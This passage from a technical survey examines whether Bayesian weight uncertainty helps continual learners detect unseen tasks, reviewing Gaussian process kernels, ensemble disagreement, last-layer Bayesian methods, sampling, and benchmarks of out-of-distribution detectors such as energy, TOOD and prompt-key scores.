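
To check whether ordinary-sized networks behave the same way, D'Angelo and Henning used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to train small networks on 20 points in two clusters on a plane. The uncertainty of ReLU networks again did not reflect where the data lay. Networks with cosine or RBF units, whose kernels resemble the RBF kernel, did much better. On a second dataset, made up of two concentric rings, the ReLU networks were not reliably uncertain in the centre or in the gap between the rings, where there was no data. A classification version of the two-cluster problem gave similar results.

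The uncertainty also depended on the prior over the weights. In a regression problem with one input, the same network fitted the data well under two prior variances, but its uncertainty away from the data differed greatly between them. A good fit to the training tasks therefore doesn't show that the prior is suitable for detecting new tasks.

These experiments make it unlikely that poor inference alone causes the problem, but they use inputs with only one or two dimensions. An earlier version of the work, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), acknowledges this limit.

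The later paper adds a test on Split MNIST. The researchers fitted a Gaussian process to 1,000 images from one task, treating the two digits as the numbers −1 and 1 so that inference stayed exact. They then used the standard deviation of the function value to separate test images of those digits from the other eight digits, or from Fashion-MNIST clothing:

| Kernel | Accuracy on the seen task | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
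|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Wide ReLU network | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Wide cosine network, weight variance 1 | 98.88% | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| Wide cosine network, weight variance 100 | 98.99% | 0.895 | 0.973 |

The RBF kernel has no clear advantage on images. Nearly all the kernels had an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.90 on the other digits, a smaller range than the variation of about 0.06 between training tasks.

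The RBF kernel does badly here because it relies on pixel-by-pixel distance. Suppose a test image of a seen digit is at a distance of 6 from its nearest training image, and an image of an unseen digit is at a distance of 5 from its own. If no other training images are close enough to matter, the unseen digit gets the lower variance at every length scale. D'Angelo and Henning found that some unfamiliar images were closer to the training data than some test images of the seen digits. The ReLU network had a different problem. In the flat slices of image space they searched, the points with the lowest uncertainty barely looked like digits.

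The table also weakens the case against ReLU networks. With exact inference, the ReLU kernel gives an unseen digit higher uncertainty than a seen one in 88% of pairs, although its variance doesn't track density. That is not reliable enough to reject single images, but it would be enough to detect most task switches. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, averaging them over ten images would raise the AUROC from 0.88 to about 0.9999.

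The test covers only one seen task, so any conclusion about a long sequence of tasks is an inference. Each new task adds regions of low variance, and the lower-variance regions of a ReLU network include images unlike any it has trained on. A new task's images could fall into one of these regions even if the network remembered all the old tasks perfectly.

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that if nobody knows how well the exact posterior detects unfamiliar inputs, a good detection score doesn't show that an approximation is close to that posterior. For instance, VGR ranks the Split MNIST tasks better than VCL does, which makes it a more useful detector but doesn't show that its posterior is more accurate.

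If a posterior were certain only near its training data, a continual learner could also generate inputs by sampling where its uncertainty is low, label them with its own predictions and replay them while learning the next task. D'Angelo and Henning demonstrated this with a kernel from a cosine network, on a curve split into left and right halves. The final predictions looked much like those from training on both halves together. The demonstration is only conceptual, because a Gaussian process stores its training data anyway. With the ReLU kernel on Split MNIST, the learner would replay images that barely resemble digits.

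### Generalising and staying uncertain

D'Angelo and Henning suggest that good generalisation can conflict with high uncertainty on new inputs. They fitted two Gaussian processes to 35 noisy points from a sine wave, one with an RBF kernel and one with a periodic kernel, which assumes that the pattern repeats. The periodic kernel had about half the error on held-out points (0.014 against 0.029), and the data were more probable under its prior. However, its predictive uncertainty stayed low far beyond the training range, while the RBF kernel's rose.

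The low uncertainty is justified if the wave continues. It conflicts with detecting new inputs, but it isn't a defect, because a learner has less reason to flag an input it can predict correctly. But certainty about an input from a new class brings no benefit. A network with outputs only for cats and cars, for example, can't classify a dog correctly, however well it generalises.

The Split MNIST results provide little support for a general trade-off. The three kernels with the lowest accuracy, including one not shown in the table, had the highest AUROCs for clothing, but their accuracy was less than a percentage point below that of the others. No such pattern appears for the unseen digits.

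Over a long sequence of tasks, a learner might acquire knowledge that applies to many of them, such as features shared by all handwritten characters. It would then presumably become more certain about new tasks of the same kind. This would help if a new task reused existing classes, but the learner would fail to flag some tasks as unseen when they introduced new classes.

### Less disagreement in larger networks

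In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) measured how mutual information changes with network size and training set size. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using either ensembles of ten networks or Monte Carlo dropout. Mutual information on MNIST fell as the networks grew, although they had expected larger networks to be more uncertain because a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways. On CIFAR-10, it was especially low for large networks with little training data, where they had expected it to peak.

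This affected detection. With CIFAR-10 as the seen data and photographed house numbers as the unseen data, the AUROC was below 0.5 for large networks with little data and for small networks with a lot of data. Detection worked well for large networks with a lot of data. With MNIST digits as the seen data, unseen clothing images had higher mutual information than the digits at every network size, though for ensembles the gap narrowed as the networks grew.

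Their expectation that size should increase uncertainty is questionable. As it widens, a Bayesian network with a suitably scaled prior approaches a Gaussian process with a fixed variance, so extra width need not add uncertainty, but should not remove it either. The wide ReLU network in the example above still has a variance of 3.18 at −2. The collapse therefore probably comes from how ensembles and dropout approximate the posterior, so better inference could fix it.

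Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation. Suppose someone trains several ensembles of $M$ networks each and treats every ensemble's average prediction as one sample. As $M$ grows, all the averages approach the same value, so disagreement between the ensembles vanishes even if the individual networks still disagree. The total mutual information splits into two parts:

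$$I_{\text{all networks}}=I_{\text{between ensembles}}+I_{\text{within ensembles}}$$

A user who sees only the averages does not see the second part. For moderate disagreement, the first part shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/M$. Kirsch suggests that a wide network acts like an ensemble of smaller ones, because its layers average over many units. Applying the result to single wide networks remains a hypothesis, because the proof covers only explicit ensembles of ensembles.

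To test explicit ensembles, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, mutual information on house numbers fell, and AUROC slowly fell too. Part of this decline may simply reflect the small number of samples, since two groups provide only two, and estimates of mutual information from so few samples are noisy and too low.

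In a repeat of the MNIST experiment, disagreement, measured by mutual information, fell on both the digits and the clothing as the networks became wider, but the AUROC rose slightly. For example, suppose the average score falls from 0.020 to 0.001 for seen images and from 0.100 to 0.020 for unseen ones. The difference shrinks from 0.080 to 0.019, but the ratio of unseen to seen scores rises from 5 to 20. The ranking can improve even though a threshold of 0.05, which suited the narrower network, misses nearly every unseen image.

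Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement by training masks that each select part of a wide network's weights. Ten such subnetworks from one trained network had almost as much mutual information as ten separately trained wide networks, and they detected clothing about as well as an ensemble of narrower networks. But when entropy was used for detection, the subnetworks did worse than the single wide network they came from, so recovering disagreement doesn't guarantee better detection. Results were mixed with pretrained image models, where the subnetworks came from different parts of the image.

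Kirsch links the hypothesis to neural tangent kernel theory, which describes infinitely wide networks, and states that such networks all learn the same function whatever their starting weights. This is true only if their initial outputs also shrink to zero. Otherwise, gradient descent removes the initial differences in output on the training data but can leave them on other inputs.

For linear models, Young gives formulas for the disagreement that remains. If the weights have prior variance $\tau^2$ and the model fits its data exactly, then the exact posterior variance and the variance across an ensemble are

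$$v_{\text{exact}}(x)=\tau^2\,\|P_N x\|^2,\qquad v_{\text{ensemble}}(x)=\alpha^2\,\|P_N x\|^2$$

Here $P_N x$ is the part of the input in directions the training data never covered, and $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\tau=1$, the ensemble's variance is only 1% of the correct value. The variance is off by the same factor for every input, so the AUROC doesn't change, but a threshold based on the correct variance would fail. Young notes that drawing the ensemble's starting weights from the prior and suitably anchoring the training to them makes its members samples from the posterior.

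Size may not be the only cause of collapse, since *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* reports it in neural networks of ordinary size that process graphs, such as road networks.

In this 2026 paper, the separately trained networks had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Their predictions still agreed when the inputs shifted and errors grew.

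In language models, the decline is gradual. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared separately trained models of similar size from several families. Their disagreement, on a measure that behaves much like mutual information, fell in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ ranged from about 0.08 to 0.20. Disagreement therefore falls by 17% to 37% when the models are ten times as large. It was higher on specialised material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, but also fell with size there.

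Ravanbakhsh and colleagues see this as a reason to use ensembles at large scale. The errors that all members share shrink even faster than disagreement does, so disagreement reveals a growing fraction of the models' errors, though it still cannot reveal the shared ones. Disagreement also fell predictably when the models shared more of their training before branching.

That last result matters for continual learners that train several small add-on modules on one pretrained model. By inference, the modules would disagree less on a new task than separately trained models would, and even less if they also shared the training on earlier tasks. A learner that adds units for every task could have a related problem, because its scores might fall as it grows. It would then need to reset its threshold even if it had forgotten nothing.

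### Less uncertainty with more data

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for detecting new inputs. With unlimited training data, the posterior collapses and the model's epistemic uncertainty about its parameters vanishes. New kinds of input still exist, so this uncertainty cannot measure whether an input is new.

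They illustrate this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. A pretrained network supplied fixed features, and only the last layer was Bayesian. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and detection worsened toward the level of an ordinary network.

Whether uncertainty also collapses at new inputs depends on the model. Suppose the earlier example has 100 observations at $x=2$ instead of one. The linear model's variance at −2 falls from 0.80 to 0.01, the same as at 2. With the RBF kernel, the variance also falls to 0.01 at 2, but at −2 it stays at 1.00. D'Angelo and Henning make the more general point that uncertainty outside the region the data come from may remain even with unlimited data.

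Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, states that if the posterior concentrates on a single function, the variance of every prediction vanishes. The weights can still be uncertain, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes the weights but not the output. A wide spread of weights is therefore not evidence that a network can still detect new tasks.

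The data may also fail to identify a single function outside the training region. Take the model

$$f(x)=wx+c\,\max(x-5,\,0)$$

and suppose all the training inputs lie between 0 and 3. The second term is zero for all of them, so the data say nothing about $c$. If $c$ has a prior variance of 1, the variance at $x=7$ is at least 4 however much data arrive. At $x=-2$, it falls towards zero. The model would flag a new task at 7 but not one at −2, because only the first activates a unit that the old data never used.

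None of this work follows a long task sequence, but Young's formula for the exact variance can be applied to one in a linear model. Suppose there are 100 feature directions, a prior variance of 1, and noise-free tasks that each cover ten new directions. A random unseen input of length 1 has an average variance of 0.9 after one task and 0.1 after nine. Seen inputs always have zero variance, so unseen inputs still rank above them, but by a shrinking margin. After ten tasks, every direction is covered and the variance is zero for all inputs, including those from unseen tasks. Real features overlap and networks keep changing them, so this example illustrates the mechanism but isn't a forecast. It still suggests that a detector could work after five tasks and fail after 50, even without any forgetting.

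### Bayesian scores with little data

If abundant data cause the problem, Bayesian scores should be most useful when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah tested this by training networks on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits. The table shows average AUROCs for detecting images from four other collections. Both entropy columns use the same formula, but the ordinary network makes only one prediction per image:

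| Training images | Ordinary network, entropy | Bayesian network, predictive entropy | Bayesian network, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.468 | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| 1,000 | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| 5,000 | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.953 |

The advantage of Bayesian entropy over ordinary entropy is largest with 500 images, at 0.39, and falls to 0.16 with 5,000. Part of this advantage may come from better classification. With 500 images, the Bayesian network classified 92.6% of digits correctly and the ordinary network 84.2%. With 5,000, the accuracies were 97.9% and 97.0%, so better classification is a much weaker explanation for the advantage that remains.

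With more data, the Bayesian scores improved in Raina and Schmah's experiment, whereas detection worsened in Li and colleagues' experiment. Both results can be right. Raina and Schmah trained the whole network, so more digits probably gave it better features. Li and colleagues kept the features fixed, so more data could only narrow the posterior of the last layer.

Starting from a pretrained network removed most of the benefit of the Bayesian approach. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, Bayesian predictive entropy had an average AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.905 for the entropy of an ordinary fine-tuned network. Mutual information did much worse on these photographs, which Raina and Schmah attribute to the simple Gaussian prior. They had used a mixture of two Gaussians on MNIST, but the images, architecture and pretraining also differed, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the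 effect of the prior.

These results suggest that Bayesian uncertainty could help continual learning most during the early tasks of a sequence, if the tasks are small and the network was not pretrained. This is an inference from single-task experiments in which all the unseen images came from different datasets than the training images. It also conflicts with Fellaji and Pennerath's results for large networks with little data, although they used ensembles and dropout instead of a variational posterior.

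### Changing the prior or the last layer

One response is to choose an architecture whose kernel depends on the distance between inputs. This works for cosine and RBF networks on toy data, but distance between pixels is a poor guide to whether two images show the same kind of object. D'Angelo and Henning suggest that a distance that reflects image similarity might solve this problem. In a task sequence, that distance would also have to suit future tasks, whose distinguishing features the learner doesn't yet know.

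Another option is to specify a prior over functions and then find a prior over weights that reproduces it. The chosen functions could, for example, vary freely away from the data, as with the RBF kernel. Existing methods enforce the desired behaviour only on a region of inputs that the user selects in advance. D'Angelo and Henning compare this to training on examples of unfamiliar data. To select a region that covers the inputs of all future tasks, the user would already need much of the information that the detector is supposed to provide.

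*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) instead puts the prior on the distribution of the data. The method, designed for reinforcement learning, samples many possible data distributions and obtains a network from each. Each distribution combines the real examples with examples from a base distribution that the user chooses. In the standard form of this prior, the base distribution has a weight of $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$ after $n$ real examples. With $\alpha=10$, that is 17% after 50 examples and 1% after 990. Sampled networks can therefore still differ where only the base distribution provides examples. This preserves uncertainty about a future task only if the base distribution covers inputs like that task's, so the user still has to anticipate new tasks, which is difficult.

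A cheaper repair makes only the last layer Bayesian. Ordinary ReLU classifiers become arbitrarily confident as an input is scaled up, because the logits grow with it. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights puts a limit on this confidence when there are two classes. If the weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $\phi$ are the features of the input, then the confidence is approximately

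$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{|\mu^\top\phi|}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}}\right)$$

When the features become very large, the numerator and the square root in the denominator grow at the same rate, so the fraction approaches a finite value. Without uncertainty about the weights, the denominator is always 1, so the confidence approaches 100%.

A limit on confidence doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar inputs are less certain than familiar ones. Suppose there is one feature, whose weight has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The confidence is 84.5% when the feature is 1, and 95.9% when it is 10, close to the limit of 96.0%. If familiar inputs have a feature value of about 1, the distant input gets higher confidence than they do, so it looks more familiar. With several features, a new input can activate features whose weights are more uncertain, and confidence can then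 fall. This happened in Kristiadi and colleagues' toy example, where the classifier was confident near the data and uncertain further away.

The limit on confidence also weakens as data accumulate. If the standard deviation of the weight falls from 1 to 0.2, the limit rises from 96.0% to 99.99999%. In a long sequence of tasks with one shared last layer, the limit could therefore become meaningless, though this is an inference from the formula. A larger prior variance would lower confidence far from the data, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. New digits are also not enlarged versions of old ones, so a theorem about inputs infinitely far from the data is of little use for a 7 that resembles a 1.

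No distribution over the last layer can restore information that the features have lost. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, because training had never required the network to tell them apart. If a dog and a cat have identical features, each setting of the last layer's weights gives the same prediction for both.

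### The case for better sampling

Weight uncertainty does sometimes grow outside the training data. In a small regression experiment in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), the spread of a Bayesian network's predictions was 1.9 times as wide outside the training range as inside it. The spread of a version with about a third of the parameters roughly doubled, from 0.047 to 0.094. Either network's spread could be used to detect the change of range, but the two would need different thresholds, because the full network's spread outside the range was only 0.048, about the same as the smaller network's spread inside it.

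In *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue that the field should replace simple approximations with sampling methods related to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They report that sampling now takes about as long as the initial training, down from 10 to 100 times as long. They also defend simple Gaussian priors, citing recent networks that perform very well with them.

Their strongest evidence for detecting unfamiliar inputs comes from fine-tuning Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary gradient descent, sampling 218 million of these parameters raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.95, but it also raised the loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40. This comparison shows a benefit from keeping several plausible settings of the weights, but not how much of that benefit a Bayesian approximation that needs less computation would have provided.

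This result is compatible with D'Angelo and Henning's argument, which is only that correct inference doesn't guarantee that Bayesian uncertainty will detect new inputs. A good sampler can reveal disagreement that a crude approximation misses, but only if the exact posterior contains it.

Sampling also leaves a practical problem for continual learning, which Sommer and Rügamer set aside. The learner has to turn its samples into a prior for the next task, the step that Kessler and colleagues blamed for forgetting in their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiment. Keeping a separate set of samples for every task would avoid this, but ten tasks with 100 samples each, at 218 million parameters per sample, would require storing 218 billion numbers.

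## Bayesian scores against other detectors in continual learning

Scoring an image with 100 weight samples takes 100 passes through the network, while many other detectors need only one. Using a distribution over the weights is therefore worth the extra computation only if it detects unseen tasks that single-pass scores miss.

### Detectors that need only one network

The simplest alternatives are the highest class probability of an ordinary network, known as the maximum softmax probability, and the entropy of its prediction.

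Energy uses the logits instead of the probabilities:

$$E(x)=\ln\sum_{k}e^{f_k(x)}$$

In this form, a high energy indicates a familiar image. Suppose a network with two classes gives one image the logits 12 and 2, and another the logits 6 and −4. The softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so both images get the same class probabilities and entropy can't separate them. Their energies, however, are 12 and 6. Using energy helps if familiar images produce larger logits, but their size can also change whenever the network trains on a new task.

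Distance-based detectors measure how far the network's features for an image lie from the average features of the nearest known class. The most common distance, the Mahalanobis distance, adjusts for the features' normal variation, as Mehta and colleagues' task inference formula does. An image far from every class gets a high score even if the network is confident about its class. The detector has to store the class averages and the features' covariance, but not the images.

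Mundt, Majumder and colleagues (2019), in *Unified Probabilistic Deep Continual Learning through Generative Replay and Open Set Recognition*, use a generative model. An encoder compresses each image into 60 numbers, a decoder reconstructs the image from them, and a linear classifier uses the same numbers to predict the class. The method finds the average position of each class in this compressed space and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances from it. For an image at distance $d$ from a class average, the outlier probability for that class is

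$$\omega=1-\exp\left[-\left(\frac{|d-\tau|}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right]$$

where $\tau$, $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ come from the fit. The score is the lowest outlier probability across the classes. With $\tau=0$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\kappa=2$, an image at a distance of 0.05 has an outlier probability of 22%, and one at 0.3 has 99.99%. The known classes therefore occupy bounded regions, whereas the linear classifier assigns every point in the space to some class. The model is probabilistic, but its distribution covers the compressed representation of the image, not the weights.

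The same regions also reduce forgetting, because the model replays only generated images that fall inside them. On Split MNIST, this raised final accuracy from 64.3% to 93.2%.

### A benchmark of 462 combinations

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* benchmarks 15 continual learning methods with 14 detectors. It also trains six of the methods with each of three techniques that prepare a network for unfamiliar images, for a total of 462 combinations. The networks are small convolutional networks that learn CIFAR-100 in 5, 10 or 20 tasks, and the unseen images come from later tasks.

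The table shows results for ten tasks with the maximum softmax probability as the score. Accuracy is an average over all checkpoints. Outlier exposure trains the network to give every class the same probability on 300,000 additional images.

| Learning method | Accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy with outlier exposure | AUROC with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all data so far | 76.3% | 74.5% | 72.6% | 76.9% |
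| ER-ACE (replay with a modified loss) | 57.2% | 65.5% | 50.7% | 66.1% |
| Plain replay of stored images | 54.4% | 64.8% | 54.1% | 71.7% |
| BiC (replay, corrects bias towards new classes) | 62.0% | 64.7% | 55.9% | 72.1% |
| iCaRL (replay, classifies by nearest class average) | 57.7% | 62.8% | 24.9% | 55.2% |
| LwF (imitates the old network's predictions) | 45.6% | 61.3% | 26.3% | 59.4% |
| DynamicER (adds new features for each task) | 59.6% | 58.3% | 66.5% | 60.8% |

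BiC with outlier exposure detects unseen classes best among the continual learners, and iCaRL with outlier exposure does worst. The extra images used for outlier exposure come from TinyImages, which is also the source of CIFAR-100, so they probably make the test easier than one with completely unexpected images.

Retraining on all the data gives an AUROC of only 74.5%. Plain replay scores about 10 points below that and 35 points below a perfect ranking, so most of its errors would probably remain even if the model forgot nothing. The new classes are hard to tell from the old ones with this score.

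Longer task sequences made detection harder. As the number of tasks rose from 5 to 20, the AUROC fell from 67.2% to 63.9% for plain replay and from 63.9% to 54.0% for DynamicER.

High accuracy did not guarantee good detection. LwF was 14 percentage points less accurate than DynamicER but had a higher AUROC. The paper concludes that a strong continual learner is necessary but not sufficient for good detection, although this example suggests it isn't strictly necessary either.

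Maximum softmax probability, entropy, energy and the largest logit worked most consistently. More complex detectors, such as the Mahalanobis distance, usually did much worse.

The benchmark supports entropy as a strong score for a single network. None of the 14 detectors uses a distribution over the weights, so the benchmark can't show whether averaging predictions over weight samples before computing entropy would improve the score. The results do suggest that the choice of Bayesian learner would matter. Elastic weight consolidation, whose penalty resembles VCL's, forgot nearly everything but the last of the ten tasks and ended with 9.1% accuracy. VCL forgot just as drastically with a shared head on Split MNIST, so a Bayesian learner with replay, such as VGR, would be a fairer candidate.

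### How new tasks affect stored features

After each task, the benchmark computes feature statistics for the new classes but does not recompute them for the old ones. Suppose a class has a single feature, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the network learns it. If later training moves the average to 4, a typical image of that class is four standard deviations from the stored average. A distance-based detector flags the image as new, even if the network still classifies it correctly.

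This helps explain why the Mahalanobis distance performed poorly. It worked best with iCaRL, where it did 12% better than on the network retrained on all the data. iCaRL classifies images by their distance from class averages, which may make its features better suited to this detector.

Distances can become less useful even if the old features stay in place. Suppose two known classes have average feature values of 0 and 10, and an unseen image has a value of 5, so it is 5 away from the nearest class. If the next task adds a class at 7, that distance falls to 2, although the old classes have not changed. ElAraby and colleagues call this effect manifold crowding. Over five CIFAR-10 tasks, the median distance from an unfamiliar image to its nearest familiar neighbour fell by 28%, while the features of old tasks changed little.

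They also compared how much different learning methods change the features of old tasks. The change correlated strongly with lost accuracy ($r=0.88$), but only weakly with lost AUROC ($r=0.37$, $p=0.27$). They conclude that the two kinds of loss have different causes. The evidence for this is limited because, judging by the p-value, they compared only about 11 methods, so the true correlation with lost AUROC could be as high as 0.8.

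A Bayesian score uses only the current weights, so it has no stored averages that can become outdated. Crowding could still affect it, because each added class makes an unfamiliar image more likely to resemble a known class.

### Correcting energy task by task

Energy doesn't rely on stored features either, but the logits of old classes tend to shrink as the network trains on new ones. Images from old tasks then look increasingly unfamiliar. TOOD, the method ElAraby and colleagues introduced in July 2026, corrects this by computing a separate energy for the classes $C_t$ of each task:

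$$E_t(x)=\ln\sum_{c\in C_t}e^{f_c(x)},\qquad S(x)=\max_t\big[E_t(x)+\mu_N-\mu_t\big]$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average of $E_t$ over stored images from task $t$, and $N$ is the latest task. The method requires the list of classes in each task, but not the task a test image comes from.

Suppose $\mu_1$ is 6 and $\mu_2$ is 18, so TOOD adds 12 to every task 1 energy:

| Image | Task 1 energy | Task 2 energy | Ordinary energy | Corrected score |
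|---|---|---|---|---|
| From task 1 | 6 | 2 | 6.0 | 18 |
| From an unseen task | 3 | 7 | 7.0 | 15 |

Ordinary energy ranks the unseen image as more familiar than the old image, and the correction reverses the order. However, TOOD also raises the task 1 energy of unseen images. If the unseen image had a task 1 energy of 7, its corrected score would be 19, and it would again rank as more familiar.

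ElAraby and colleagues tested TOOD with five learning methods on CIFAR-10. The unseen images came from other datasets, not from later tasks. DER replays stored images together with the outputs the network originally gave them, and WA rescales the output weights of new classes:

| Learning method | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | TOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 63.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| BiC | 68.3% | 67.2% | 71.6% |
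| DER | 69.0% | 61.2% | 69.3% |
| WA | 74.2% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| LwF | 66.3% | 72.2% | 73.2% |

TOOD's largest improvement over energy is 8.1 AUROC points, with DER, but there it only matches the maximum softmax probability. Its main advantage in this test is that it does at least as well as both simpler scores with every learning method. TOOD's score also includes a bonus for images that activate one task much more strongly than the others, which helps with DER but slightly reduces the AUROC with BiC.

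On CIFAR-100, the better of TOOD's two versions raised the AUROC of the energy score from 58.1% to 58.9% with iCaRL and from 65.6% to 68.8% with BiC. On a sequence of 100 ImageNet tasks, TOOD raised the AUROC from 59.2% to 65.2% with BiC and from 70.2% to 71.4% with DER, but lowered it from 70.1% to 65.7% with WA. The paper calls the 4.4-point drop with WA marginal, although the gain with BiC was 6.0 points. Each of these ImageNet results comes from a single run.

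Retraining can help more than correcting the scores. BER fine-tunes the network for ten epochs to separate the energies of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. With iCaRL on CIFAR-10, it reached 73.5%, compared with 66.5% for TOOD. With BiC, TOOD did better, reaching 71.6% compared with 69.5% for BER.

A Bayesian score might benefit from a similar correction. If a learner is more uncertain about older tasks, subtracting each task's typical uncertainty could reduce false alarms. ElAraby and colleagues did not test this, and correcting distances separately for each task lowered the AUROC by 0.8 points.

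### Adding a geometric score without stored images

TOOD needs example images from every task. Udayangani and colleagues avoid this by using information that their continual learner already keeps. The learner starts with a frozen pretrained image model and trains a small set of additional inputs, called prompts, for each task. Every prompt has a key, a list of numbers that training pulls towards the features of that task's images. The detector multiplies the maximum softmax probability by the image's similarity to the closest key:

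$$S(x)=\max_k p(k)\cdot\frac{1+\max_j\cos\big(q(x),\kappa_j\big)}{2}$$

Here $q(x)$ are the image's features in the frozen model and $\kappa_j$ are the keys. If the network is 90% confident about two images whose similarities to their closest keys are 0.6 and 0.2, their scores are 0.72 and 0.54, so the second image looks less familiar despite the equal confidence.

The method also replaces the output layer with a form of Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN). The new layer passes each feature through a row of bell-shaped functions that each respond to a limited range of values, instead of weighting the feature directly. Udayangani and colleagues make the bells narrower for older tasks, so that images just outside the range of an old class produce a clearly different response. With five tasks, the width rises in equal steps from half the default for the first task to the full default for the last.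 The closest key determines the width used for a test image.

They tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species (CUB-200) and on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 kinds of object. The unseen images came from the next task. The table shows the AUROC at the end of sequences of 5, 10 and 20 tasks:

| Output layer and score | Birds, 5 / 10 / 20 tasks | ImageNet-R, 5 / 10 / 20 tasks |
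|---|---|---|
| Linear, maximum softmax probability | 79.3 / 77.4 / 79.6% | 85.4 / 86.3 / 85.3% |
| Linear, entropy | 82.4 / 81.5 / 80.6% | 87.2 / 88.0 / 86.5% |
| Ordinary KAN, largest logit | 85.4 / 82.7 / 80.7% | 87.3 / 87.5 / 86.8% |
| Full method | 86.4 / 82.0 / 84.8% | 85.9 / 86.9 / 86.1% |

In AUROC, the full method is clearly best on birds with 20 tasks, but entropy with an ordinary linear layer does better on ImageNet-R for all three sequence lengths. The full method compares better on FPR95. With 20 ImageNet-R tasks, its FPR95 is 42.6%, compared with 52.6% for entropy with a linear layer. However, FPR95 varied more between runs than AUROC, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points for an ordinary KAN in that setting.

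The keys contributed little to the AUROC, raising it from 85.7% to 86.2% in one comparison of geometric scores on birds. In the same test, scoring images by their distance to the features of 1,000 stored images gave an AUROC of only 57.2%. Freezing the pretrained model keeps those features from drifting, but it doesn't ensure that distance separates bird species.

These results set a high baseline for Bayesian methods. Switching from maximum softmax probability to entropy raised the linear layer's AUROC on birds by 1.1 to 4.1 points without extra passes. If a Bayesian learner is compared only with maximum softmax probability, a gain from using entropy could therefore be mistaken for a benefit of weight uncertainty.

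### A direct test of weight uncertainty

Mundt and colleagues provide a direct comparison. They trained their models on Fashion-MNIST clothing and tested them on six other datasets, with thresholds that accepted 95% of the clothing images held out for validation. They then retrained the models and used 50 passes of Monte Carlo dropout to represent uncertainty about the weights. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar inputs detected, averaged over the six datasets:

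| Model and score | Without weight samples | With 50 weight samples |
|---|---|---|
| Joint generative model, entropy | 52.2% | 70.1% |
| Joint generative model, bounded regions | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Separate classifier, entropy | 52.1% | 59.7% |
| Separate classifier, bounded regions | 83.1% | 60.5% |

Weight samples made entropy considerably better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but bounded regions in the joint model detected far more of these inputs, with or without the samples. Mundt and colleagues conclude that the samples do not justify the added computation. With the separate classifier, dropout made the bounded regions much less effective, although the paper describes dropout's overall effect on detection as positive.

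Dropout is a crude approximation to the posterior, and retraining with it also changes what the network learns, so the samples may not account for the whole difference. The unfamiliar inputs, which included photographs and spoken digits converted into images, were also very different from clothing, and bounded regions might have much more difficulty detecting a new kind of shoe.

The models in this test had also learned only one dataset, so the result does not show how the scores compare after a sequence of tasks. The benchmark and the experiments of ElAraby and Udayangani and their colleagues use task sequences but include no score from a weight posterior. Henning and colleagues' task inference results are closer to the comparison needed. In those results, separately trained point estimates did about as well as Gaussian posteriors on Split MNIST.

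A conclusive test would train the same replay-based learner with and without a distribution over its weights, bring both versions to similar accuracy, and compare their predictive entropy on the next task at every checkpoint. Measuring mutual information as well would show whether disagreement among sampled weights helps detect unseen tasks beyond what entropy does.

### Probabilistic learners and pretrained models

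*NPCL* (2023) uses neural processes, which represent uncertainty about a whole function through a small set of random variables instead of a distribution over all the weights. Some of these variables are shared across tasks, and others are specific to one task. Using entropy to choose the output head improved on ordinary replay, and the paper also uses the method's uncertainty to identify new data.

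*CLAP4CLIP* (2024) adapts CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. It learns a distribution over text features for each task, using a small encoder per task and a module that all tasks share. This adds little memory. The paper presents detecting new data as one use of the method, and says existing continual learning methods are less suited to it. Both methods place their distributions over internal variables or features, so their results are not direct evidence about weight posteriors.

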